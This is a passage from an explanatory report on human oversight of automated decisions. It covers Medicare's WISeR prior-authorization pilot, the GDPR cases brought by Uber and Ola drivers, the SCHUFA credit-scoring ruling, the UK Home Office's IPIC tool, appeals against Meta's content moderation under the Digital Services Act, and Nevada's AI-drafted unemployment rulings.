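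CMS defends the WISeR pilot as a way to reduce treatment that is fraudulent, wasteful or of little benefit. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) gives an estimate that Medicare spent $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. The pilot does not change what Medicare covers, and it excludes emergency care. CMS may also exempt doctors with good records from review. A refusal can benefit a patient who would otherwise have an operation that does not work.

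The companies earn a percentage of the savings attributed to their reviews. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* contrasts this with how Medicare pays the regional contractors that normally process its claims. Their pay covers the cost of their reviews and does not rise when they refuse more. WISeR has safeguards against excessive refusals. A clinician must review every refusal, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor scores on quality measures reduce its pay.

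Losing the payment is a weak deterrent if few people appeal. Suppose a company earns $100 for a refusal, and wrongly refused patients appeal and win as often as in the nursing-facility figures, in about 17% of cases. Its expected payment for a wrongful refusal is still

$100 × (1 − 0.18 × 0.95) = about $83

To remove the company's gain from wrongful refusals, CMS would have to charge it a further penalty of about $485 for each reversal, nearly five times the original fee. Nobody has published an appeal rate for WISeR, and doctors who want payment may appeal more often than nursing-facility patients do. But losing the fee alone would cancel the gain only if the company expected every wrongful refusal to be successfully appealed.

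The clinician who must approve each refusal could provide a stronger check if given enough time and access to the full medical record. But the clinician works for a company that earns more when Medicare pays less. The approval requirement prevents software from refusing a request on its own, but it does not make the review independent.

The formal appeal takes place outside the company, before reviewers who do not share in the savings. Under traditional Medicare's ordinary procedure, a doctor whose request fails can resubmit it with more evidence, but cannot appeal until Medicare has refused an actual claim. The appeal then goes to the regional claims contractor, and later to another outside contractor and an administrative law judge. To appeal, the doctor must therefore treat the patient first, without knowing whether anyone will pay. Patients whose doctors won't take that risk never get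 an outside review, and their cases do not appear in the overturn rate.

Early problems at the companies had more to do with administration than with AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about WISeR, and in October 2026 it obtained letters that CMS had sent between January and March. CMS had confronted four of the six companies:

| Company and state | What CMS raised | Company's reply |
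|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days, against a limit of three | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, and said they did not affect clinical reviews |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and patterns of refusals that raised questions | None in the released records |
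| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal still did not work after an extended deadline | None in the released records |

Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. They do suggest that CMS was watching the companies closely, and CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. But a patient who receives no decision, or a letter with no reasons, has little basis for an appeal. An April survey of 16 Washington hospitals by their trade association found that procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The hospitals have a financial interest in the dispute, and the survey covers only the first few months.

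In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. The finding gave lawmakers 60 days to force votes on repeal (Becker's Hospital Review, *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*). In June a Republican-led House committee approved a ban on spending federal money on WISeR. But in July the Senate rejected an attempt to end the pilot by 46 votes to 50, along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

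The House committee's bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to add a ban to the next one. Democrats, who led the repeal attempts, take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, but a repeal would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

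## Uber and Ola drivers: what European law counts as a human decision

European judges have had to decide how much a person must do before a decision counts as human, a question that also applies to WISeR's clinicians. The best-known case concerns four drivers whom Uber removed from its app after fraud-detection software flagged them. Three worked in Britain and one in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*. Uber told each driver that it had found fraud and that its decision was final, but gave details to only one.

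Uber said that its staff had made these decisions. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, gives Uber's account of the process. Software applied dozens of rules to look for fraud and alerted a risk team, where two employees made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the alert. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the two had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

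### Article 22 and its gap

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

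Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to the regulators' guidelines, quoted on the Dutch law blog Zwenneblog (2022), a decision falls outside the rule if a person assesses the case and takes other factors into account. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, adds that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a symbolic gesture is not enough. But usually only the organisation knows what its reviewer did. If it can pass off a quick confirmation as a review, it can avoid Article 22 with a few minutes of staff time.

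### What evidence the court wanted

The Amsterdam District Court reached opposite conclusions about Uber within three weeks. In February 2021, in a case Uber did not defend, it declared that Uber's deactivations were automated. In March, in a second case, it found that people had decided to deactivate four drivers. Those drivers had not contested Uber's description of its risk team, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The court did not test what the team had done in either case. Uber nevertheless told Computer Weekly that the court had confirmed its "meaningful human involvement" (*Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*).

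The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's description more closely. It found that Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions about three of the four drivers. There was also no sign that Uber had contacted these three or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court), so the decisions counted as solely automated.

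The fourth driver lost. Uber said that it had interviewed him before the deactivation, he did not dispute this, and the court thought it plausible that a person had intervened. An interview is worth looking for because it can give the reviewer evidence that the software did not have, whereas two employees who read the same alert can easily repeat the same mistake. But an employee can also listen to a driver and then follow the alert anyway, so an interview is better evidence that someone reviewed the case than that they reviewed it well.

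The court expected Uber, which held the records, to show that its human review was real. In the Horizon trials, by contrast, subpostmasters had to cast doubt on software whose fault records they could not see.

### Explanations and trade secrets

The court ruled the same day on two related cases, in which other Uber drivers and drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, had requested information. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, lists the processes the court treated as automated decisions across the three cases, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating a "fraud probability score".

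The companies had to disclose which factors they had considered and, in general terms, how much weight each carried, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Uber and Ola argued that this would expose trade secrets and, in Uber's case, help fraudsters avoid detection. The fraud risk is real, because a driver who knows the exact threshold for suspicious detours can stay just below it. But the court held that the risk did not justify withholding everything, since the companies could give a partial explanation.

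The court also ruled that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. If human involvement puts a decision outside Article 22, the person affected therefore loses this right too. Metikoš criticises that reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

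### Enforcement against Uber

The drivers did not get their information promptly after winning. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824.99 million, for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough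 about these decisions. It said Uber had since stopped both violations.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the temporary suspensions, which could also leave a driver without income.

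*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding behind the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the fine does little to settle how much human review is enough. The three drivers who won in 2023 had a harder case to make, because Uber could point to employees who had supposedly looked at the drivers' files.

Separate EU legislation on platform work, passed in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. It also protects staff from dismissal or other punishment for overriding an automated decision. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The rules prohibit the fully automated suspensions at issue in the fine, but a court may still have to decide whether a person who clicked a button made the decision.

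### When a score is the decision

The first Article 22 case to reach the EU Court of Justice concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how its scoring worked, but kept the details secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score because it had not calculated it.

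In December 2023 the court held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges wanted to prevent companies from avoiding Article 22 by having one organisation calculate the score and another formally refuse the loan.

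After the ruling, an organisation can no longer show that a decision was human merely by pointing to a loan officer, because a court can ask how far the score determined what the officer did. But the ruling sets no numerical threshold for "strongly", and it concerned a score that SCHUFA sent to a different company. A judge might apply the same reasoning to an alert that Uber's software sends to Uber's own employees, but the ruling does not directly settle that.

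Agreement with a score also does not prove that the officer relied on it. A careful officer who reads payslips and bank statements will often agree with a good score. To establish whether the officer relied on the score, a court would need to know what the officer looked at, or what the officer decided before seeing the score.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on how automated decisions must be explained, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her personal data to reach that result. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be sufficient, but it might be enough to tell her how far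 different data would have changed the result.

That kind of explanation helps people find errors in their records. If a company tells a customer that she would have passed with two fewer missed payments, she can check whether she missed any. But she can't judge from the explanation whether missed payments deserve so much weight, because she would need evidence about many other customers.

The court also stopped companies from deciding for themselves what counts as a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that a German court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it calculated individual scores. These rights help only people who invoke them, and the article also cites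 Dutch research in which almost 40% of people did not know they could ask for a person to step in.

### The Home Office tool

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration case officials should deal with next and what action to take. The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted manuals and impact assessments after a year-long freedom of information dispute. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that, according to the training manuals, officials who reject a recommendation about returning someone to their home country must tick boxes and write an explanation, while those who agree click "accept" and confirm that other records are up to date, without having to explain why.

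Good evidence supports the report that officials must give reasons only when they reject a recommendation. However, that evidence concerns recommendations about returns, and the Home Office may have changed the procedure since.

A simple calculation shows how such a rule builds deference into the work. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that the recommendation is wrong. Getting the case right is worth 1 to him, and writing an explanation costs him k on the same scale. He rejects the recommendation only if

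p − k > 1 − p, which means p > (1 + k) / 2

If rejecting a recommendation has no downside for him, he rejects whenever he thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If k is 0.4, he rejects only when he is more than 70% sure it is wrong, so he accepts every recommendation that he thinks has a 50–70% chance of being wrong. Training him about automation bias would not help, because he already trusts his own judgement and knows the tool can err. His managers cannot see the problem, because the record is the same whether he accepts with doubt or with confidence.

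The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool and says that a caseworker reviews every recommendation and must consider each case on its merits. When the Guardian asked whether the procedure favoured accepting the recommendations, the department declined to comment. Its account shows that a person takes part, but not that the person is as free to disagree with a recommendation as to agree with it.

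One reason to make officials explain why they reject a recommendation is that their explanations can reveal faults in the tool. Another is that when American judges overrode bail recommendations, most made worse predictions than the algorithm. Making rejection somewhat harder would be sensible if IPIC's recommendations were better than caseworkers' own judgement. The Home Office could also require explanations for a random sample of acceptances, chosen after the official has decided. This would provide the same feedback while putting less pressure on officials to agree.

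### Current rules on human oversight

Lawmakers and regulators have begun to describe what a reviewer must be able to do, instead of only requiring that one exists.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | What it adds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations in Britain | A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved | In force since February 2026 |
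| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Overseers must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 in fields such as credit, employment, benefits and migration |
| European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist | EU institutions | Detailed tests of reviewers' authority, time and performance | Voluntary, published in May 2026 |

The British Act puts the regulators' idea of meaningful involvement into law. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can add detail by regulation. But the Act also lets organisations make most significant decisions without human involvement, if they inform the person and allow them to respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits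 remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Employers therefore have less need to use a token reviewer to make automation lawful, but may still want one to avoid these safeguards.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to PPC Land. An organisation could then automate a decision even if a person could have made it instead.

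Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias explicitly and requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it. Another article requires the organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. General training and warnings achieved little in many experiments, so awareness is a modest aim. The power to override and stop the system matters more, if managers give staff time to use it.

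The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them, even if a person made the final decision. This right, which was not in the Commission's original proposal, would close much of the gap Metikoš identified. The EU postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products will not apply until August 2028.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published guidance on this in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It rejects the assumption that human supervision alone stops a decision from being automated. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises organisations to treat the system as if it were operating alone. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, though the EDPS does not present it as an interpretation of the law.

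The report also describes people who lacked the authority to intervene. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turns these concerns into tests organisations can carry out. An organisation should state in the job description that staff may override the system, cap their workload and let them halt the whole system without fear of punishment. It should also record every override, have staff decide some cases without the system, and sometimes plant false results to see whether staff notice. For decisions with serious effects, at least two people should review the case independently. The checklist is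 a self-assessment, so an institution that fails these tests faces no penalty under it.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who had studied risk scores with Chen, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm even when lawmakers mean well. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise an official's discretion to override the algorithm, and some require meaningful oversight. He argues that all three approaches depend on abilities that most research suggests people lack, because people follow bad advice, override good advice and give too much weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises.

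Green's second argument is that oversight rules legitimise algorithms that governments should not be using. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score serves no purpose if it may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway. To improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, and then its accuracy and fairness matter. By relying on discretion, the court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough to use.

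Oversight can also shift blame onto junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators deserved some blame, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to use a system that produced mostly false matches.

Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. Green thinks officials who distrust an algorithm enough to expect frequent overrides should improve it or stop using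 it. The EDPS checklist contains much the same advice.

Some reviewers do catch errors when they have information of their own, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did. Green's evidence is strongest against reviewers who see little beyond the algorithm's output, and he does not propose simply removing people from decisions. A reviewer can also be useful without having the final word. Suppose a system is right in 95% of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer working independently is right in 90%.

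| Illustrative cases | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 855 | 95 |
| System wrong | 45 | 5 |

If the reviewer's answer always prevails, errors double from 50 to 100, as Green would predict. But the reviewer and the system disagree in only 140 cases, which include 45 of the system's 50 errors. An agency could gather more evidence in those 140 cases before anyone decides. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should have a procedure for resolving disagreements, which could work this way.

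Courts can use the same arithmetic to question a very low override rate. An independent reviewer can agree with a system 99% of the time only if both are right at least 99% of the time. A company whose staff almost never disagree with its software should therefore be able to show that both are extremely accurate. If it cannot, its reviewers are probably not independent. A high override rate does not prove quality either, since the reviewer is wrong in 95 of the 140 disagreements in the example.

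Institutional approval can also fail. Officials removed the references to income averaging from the Robodebt proposal before an Australian cabinet committee considered it. Dutch politicians knew that the childcare benefit rules were severe and rejected amendments to soften them. Green's requirement to publish the evidence would have made the Australian omission harder to hide, but it would not have changed the minds of Dutch politicians who wanted severe rules. Approval before launch also cannot detect errors that appear later, when the law or the applicants change, so an agency would still need people who can recognise a wrong decision. Green's proposal covers governments, so a company such as Uber would not need democratic approval.

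## Social media moderation: internal appeals compared with outside review

Social media companies automate more decisions than any government agency. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users one appeal inside the company and another to an outside body. The act also requires large platforms to publish figures on both.

### How Facebook removes posts and accounts

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of software that the company uses to enforce its rules. Rate limits block accounts that act too fast, as bots do. Matching software compares each new item with a list of pictures, videos, links and texts that Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually removes any copy. AI classifiers estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule, so they can also catch posts unlike any on the list. A classifier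 may leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or pass it to a human reviewer.

In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other unpaid items in the EU, 81% of them automatically. It also closed 108.7 million accounts, 97% of them automatically. Facebook had about 264 million monthly users there, so most of the closed accounts were presumably fake.

Meta tests new software by logging what it would have done and having people check the results. Once the software is live, Meta monitors how many users appeal and how many win. If those figures look abnormal, engineers may investigate, and Meta may re-check an entry in the matching list or retire a faulty classifier.

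### What happens on appeal

Users can ask Meta to review a removal again. In the same six months, Facebook received 2.25 million appeals over removed posts and restored 786,000 posts (35%). It received 3.8 million appeals over closed accounts and restored 862,000 accounts (23%). These percentages are approximate because some restorations followed appeals from earlier periods. Across all platforms, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million internal appeals in two years, of which 30% succeeded.

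The success rate of appeals depends heavily on the rule at issue. Facebook users won about 12% of appeals over hateful conduct, 55% over nudity and 94% over cybersecurity. The 94% rate suggests that the software was repeating a mistake, but users had appealed against fewer than 3% of the cybersecurity removals. As with Medicare denials, the overturn rate does not show how many of the removals that were not appealed were wrong.

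Meta also publishes the share of all automated actions it later reverses, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For Facebook posts, the share ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, for which Meta had one reviewer. A low share can mean that the software is accurate or that users rarely appeal.

Users have had little chance to give reviewers new evidence. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let users challenge its decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users could not explain their appeals or attach supporting evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Reviewers therefore had to judge a joke or a quoted insult without hearing from the person who posted it. Some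 reviewers also have a tool that highlights slurs, which could draw their attention away from the context, much as heatmaps seem to have done with radiologists.

Meta denied breaking the law. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană acuză platformele Facebook și Instagram că au încălcat legislația UE* quotes a spokesperson who was confident that the changes Meta had already made to its appeal process met the requirements. Meta later offered commitments, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to add a text box for the user's explanation and start accepting up to three supporting files. Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram* reports that Meta avoided a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and that other investigations of the company continue.

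The text box will help only if whoever decides the appeal considers what the user writes.

### Whether a person must decide

Article 20 of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely" by automated means. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording may allow software to handle individual complaints while qualified staff supervise the process, although the more obvious reading is that a person must look at each complaint. The word "solely" raised a similar problem in Uber's case under the GDPR.

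Meta does not publish how many appeals its staff decide. It reports that staff handle every notice of illegal content manually and that the median notice takes 9.2 hours. The median appeal by a user whose content or account Meta has restricted takes 0.9 hours. The difference may mean that software decides many appeals, but appeals could also be simpler than notices, or Meta could assign more staff to them.

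Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) is clearer about closed accounts, promising that people make the final decision on appeals. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC, describes a case that is hard to reconcile with this promise. In September 2026 Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. She could reach only chatbots, and nobody told her which rule her Facebook account had broken.

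European law did not protect Ault in Canada. A person may have looked at her case in those few minutes, but if so, the review resembled the kind that the Amsterdam appeal court called little more than symbolic.

### The argument from scale

Platforms argue that they cannot moderate by hand, and for first decisions they are right. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* states that users produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in three months, and that Meta removed less than 1% of them. If the total was 200 billion, and each reviewer spent ten seconds on an item and worked 400 hours a quarter, Meta would need about 1.4 million reviewers. Its safety and security team has about 40,000 people. TikTok has 178 million users in the EU and removed 112 million items there in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

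Software can also be more accurate than people. According to Meta, its newer AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Users are better off if they are never wrongly accused than if they have to win an appeal. Meta also says the AI works in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the company previously covered about 80 languages.

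By the same calculation, human review of appeals is much more feasible. Facebook's EU users made about 6.1 million appeals over posts and accounts in six months. If each appeal took five minutes and each reviewer worked 800 hours in that period, reviewing them all would take about 630 people. Instagram appeals and complaints from people who had reported a post would add to the total, and fraudsters might submit appeals in bulk if each one guaranteed human review. Even so, the number of reviewers needed is within the capacity of a company that had about 5,900 EU moderators in its latest report.

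That figure was about 7,700 in March 2026, according to Social Media Today, which links the fall to Meta's wider move towards AI. Meta's classifiers learn from the labels that human reviewers attach to posts, and people check samples of the classifiers' decisions. Cutting moderators therefore leaves fewer people who can tell Meta when its software is wrong. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the potential gains but want independent oversight and published test results.

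### Outside dispute bodies

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. The platform pays for the procedure, and users generally pay nothing, though Hungary's body charges a small fee. The decision does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the body in good faith. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine certified bodies in eight countries. Two of the team work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin.

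This arrangement removes the platform's control over the reviewer but gives review bodies an incentive to favour users. Users choose where to take their disputes, so a body that often rules for them may attract more business. Certification requires independence and expertise, which should limit the problem.

Appeals Centre Europe, another of these bodies, decides whether a platform followed its own rules. It first asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without judging the case. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the outcomes for April 2025 to March 2026.

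| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of all decisions but 59% of those in which the Centre saw the content. Only the second figure is evidence about the quality of moderation. The same distinction applies to User Rights, which found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases but in 72.1% of those it reviewed on substance.

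Defaults were most common in disputes over suspended accounts. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Platforms sometimes told the Centre they could not find the content, and sometimes sent only the text of the user's profile.

Restoring every account whose owner won by default would still not be sensible. Across all platforms, the Centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions on the merits and agreed with the platform in about 65% of them. If the default cases were similar, restoring them all would bring back nearly two rightly suspended users for each wrongly suspended one. The default cases may differ, however, because the platforms determined which cases the Centre could examine.

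### Why the two success rates differ

Facebook's internal appeals and the Centre's merits decisions produce very different percentages.

| Facebook disputes | Internal appeals that succeeded, January–June 2025 | Appeals Centre cases overturned on the merits, April 2025–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that Facebook removed | 35% of 2.25 million | 55% of 341 |
| Reported posts that Facebook left up | 10% of 1.94 million | 55% of 599 |

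The fivefold difference may partly reflect which appeals each reviewer receives, so it doesn't show that the Centre is five times better at spotting harmful posts. Many people report a post only because they dislike it, and appeal when Facebook leaves it up. By contrast, three civil society groups that monitor hate speech and know the rules well brought the appeals behind more than 1,000 of the Centre's merits decisions on reported posts that four platforms had left up. As with British benefit appeals, people who go to an outside body may also have stronger cases. To compare the reviewers fairly, someone would have to give both the same appeals.

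Facebook received 491 decisions from outside bodies in the first half of 2025, fewer than one for every 12,000 internal appeals over posts and accounts. Outside review is also slow. The Appeals Centre took an average of 65 days, a long time for someone who earns a living from an account.

Users who win an outside review often find that the platform does not act on the decision. Meta reported that it had implemented 32% of the outside decisions on Facebook. User Rights calculated that TikTok handled content as it had recommended in close to 90% of cases and Meta's platforms in about 13%, including cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. People who complained about Meta got what they wanted in fewer than 7% of cases, compared with 69% for TikTok.

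The law is the same for both companies, so non-binding decisions can work when a platform cooperates. Even Meta complied in the case of a Czech photographer, whose artistic nude Facebook had removed although the nipples were blurred, as its rules required. The Appeals Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute. But the three civil society groups won more than two thirds of their roughly 1,000 disputes, and the Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had acted on.

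Meta complies with decisions much less often than TikTok. A platform may reasonably reject a decision that misreads its rules, and default decisions give it no reasons to consider, but neither point explains the difference between the two companies. Regulators, platforms and dispute bodies are now discussing common standards for sharing content, and the Centre wants platforms to report whether they follow each decision.

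### The Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board as a form of outside review and funds it through a trust. The Board began taking cases in 2020. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the Board's advice on policy. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though a response may be a refusal.

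The Board hears few cases, but one case can expose a fault that affects thousands of posts. Its 2022 decision *Colombian police cartoon* concerned a drawing of police violence that Meta had wrongly added to its matching list. The software then removed copies of it automatically. Of the 215 users who appealed to Meta, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon on the list and the software kept removing copies until the Board took up the case.

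The Board recommended that Meta re-check entries when many users appeal and win. This part of the system appears to have changed, since Meta now describes a similar check, though it does not say how many successful appeals trigger it.

The Board has made less progress on account closures. In its first such case, decided in June 2026, it upheld Meta's decision to close an account that threatened a journalist with violence. But in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, the Oversight Board criticises Meta for closing accounts under two inconsistent systems, one of which it calls "one and done". More than 750 people and groups sent comments. Many said they had been unable to appeal or that decisions seemed fully automated even on appeal, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. The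 Board made no formal recommendations, and it is unclear whether Meta will follow its suggestions.

Meta itself had referred that case to the Board. A company that chooses the test case can pick a decision that is easy to defend, and few people would object to banning someone who threatens a journalist. Funding also matters, though the Board recently secured more money to continue through 2028 (Perez, 2026, *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency*).

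On 2 December 2026 the Oversight Board announced another account case in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The Instagram account had a racial slur in its name and showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture. A case like Ault's, in which the user did not know which rule she had broken, would be a harder test of Meta's appeal process.

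## AI systems that review AI decisions

Nevada's unemployment agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), has been more open than Meta about using AI in appeals. It bought a system from Google that drafts the rulings. By 2023, the pandemic had left it with a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a referee at the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) holds a hearing and writes a ruling. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes a Google system that does much of the writing. The system receives the hearing transcript and case documents, searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and recommends approving, refusing or modifying the claim. The referee signs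 and issues the recommendation, or revises it if they disagree, in which case DETR investigates the discrepancy.

The referee has heard the witnesses, so she has evidence that a reviewer with only a file would lack, as DETR's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, pointed out in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). He said the AI needed two minutes to produce a decision and the referee another three to five to check it. In five minutes, she can compare the draft with her memory of a hearing that may have lasted five hours, but she can't check it against the transcript. She also sees the model's answer before writing down her own, and in some experiments this order made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

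Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, told Gizmodo that DETR would save as much time as it hoped only if its referees reviewed the drafts superficially. DETR's later estimates partly support her. In The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, officials estimated that the AI takes five minutes and the human review another 10 to 30, while the old process took from 10 minutes to several hours. On those figures, the tool makes the simplest appeals slower but saves hours on complicated ones, where a short review is most likely to miss something.

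A claimant may be unable to correct an error that the referee misses. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, explained that a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. If a referee signs a draft that contains an invented fact, the court may have to accept that fact. State senator Dina Neal also objects that DETR can put claimants' cases through the system without their consent.

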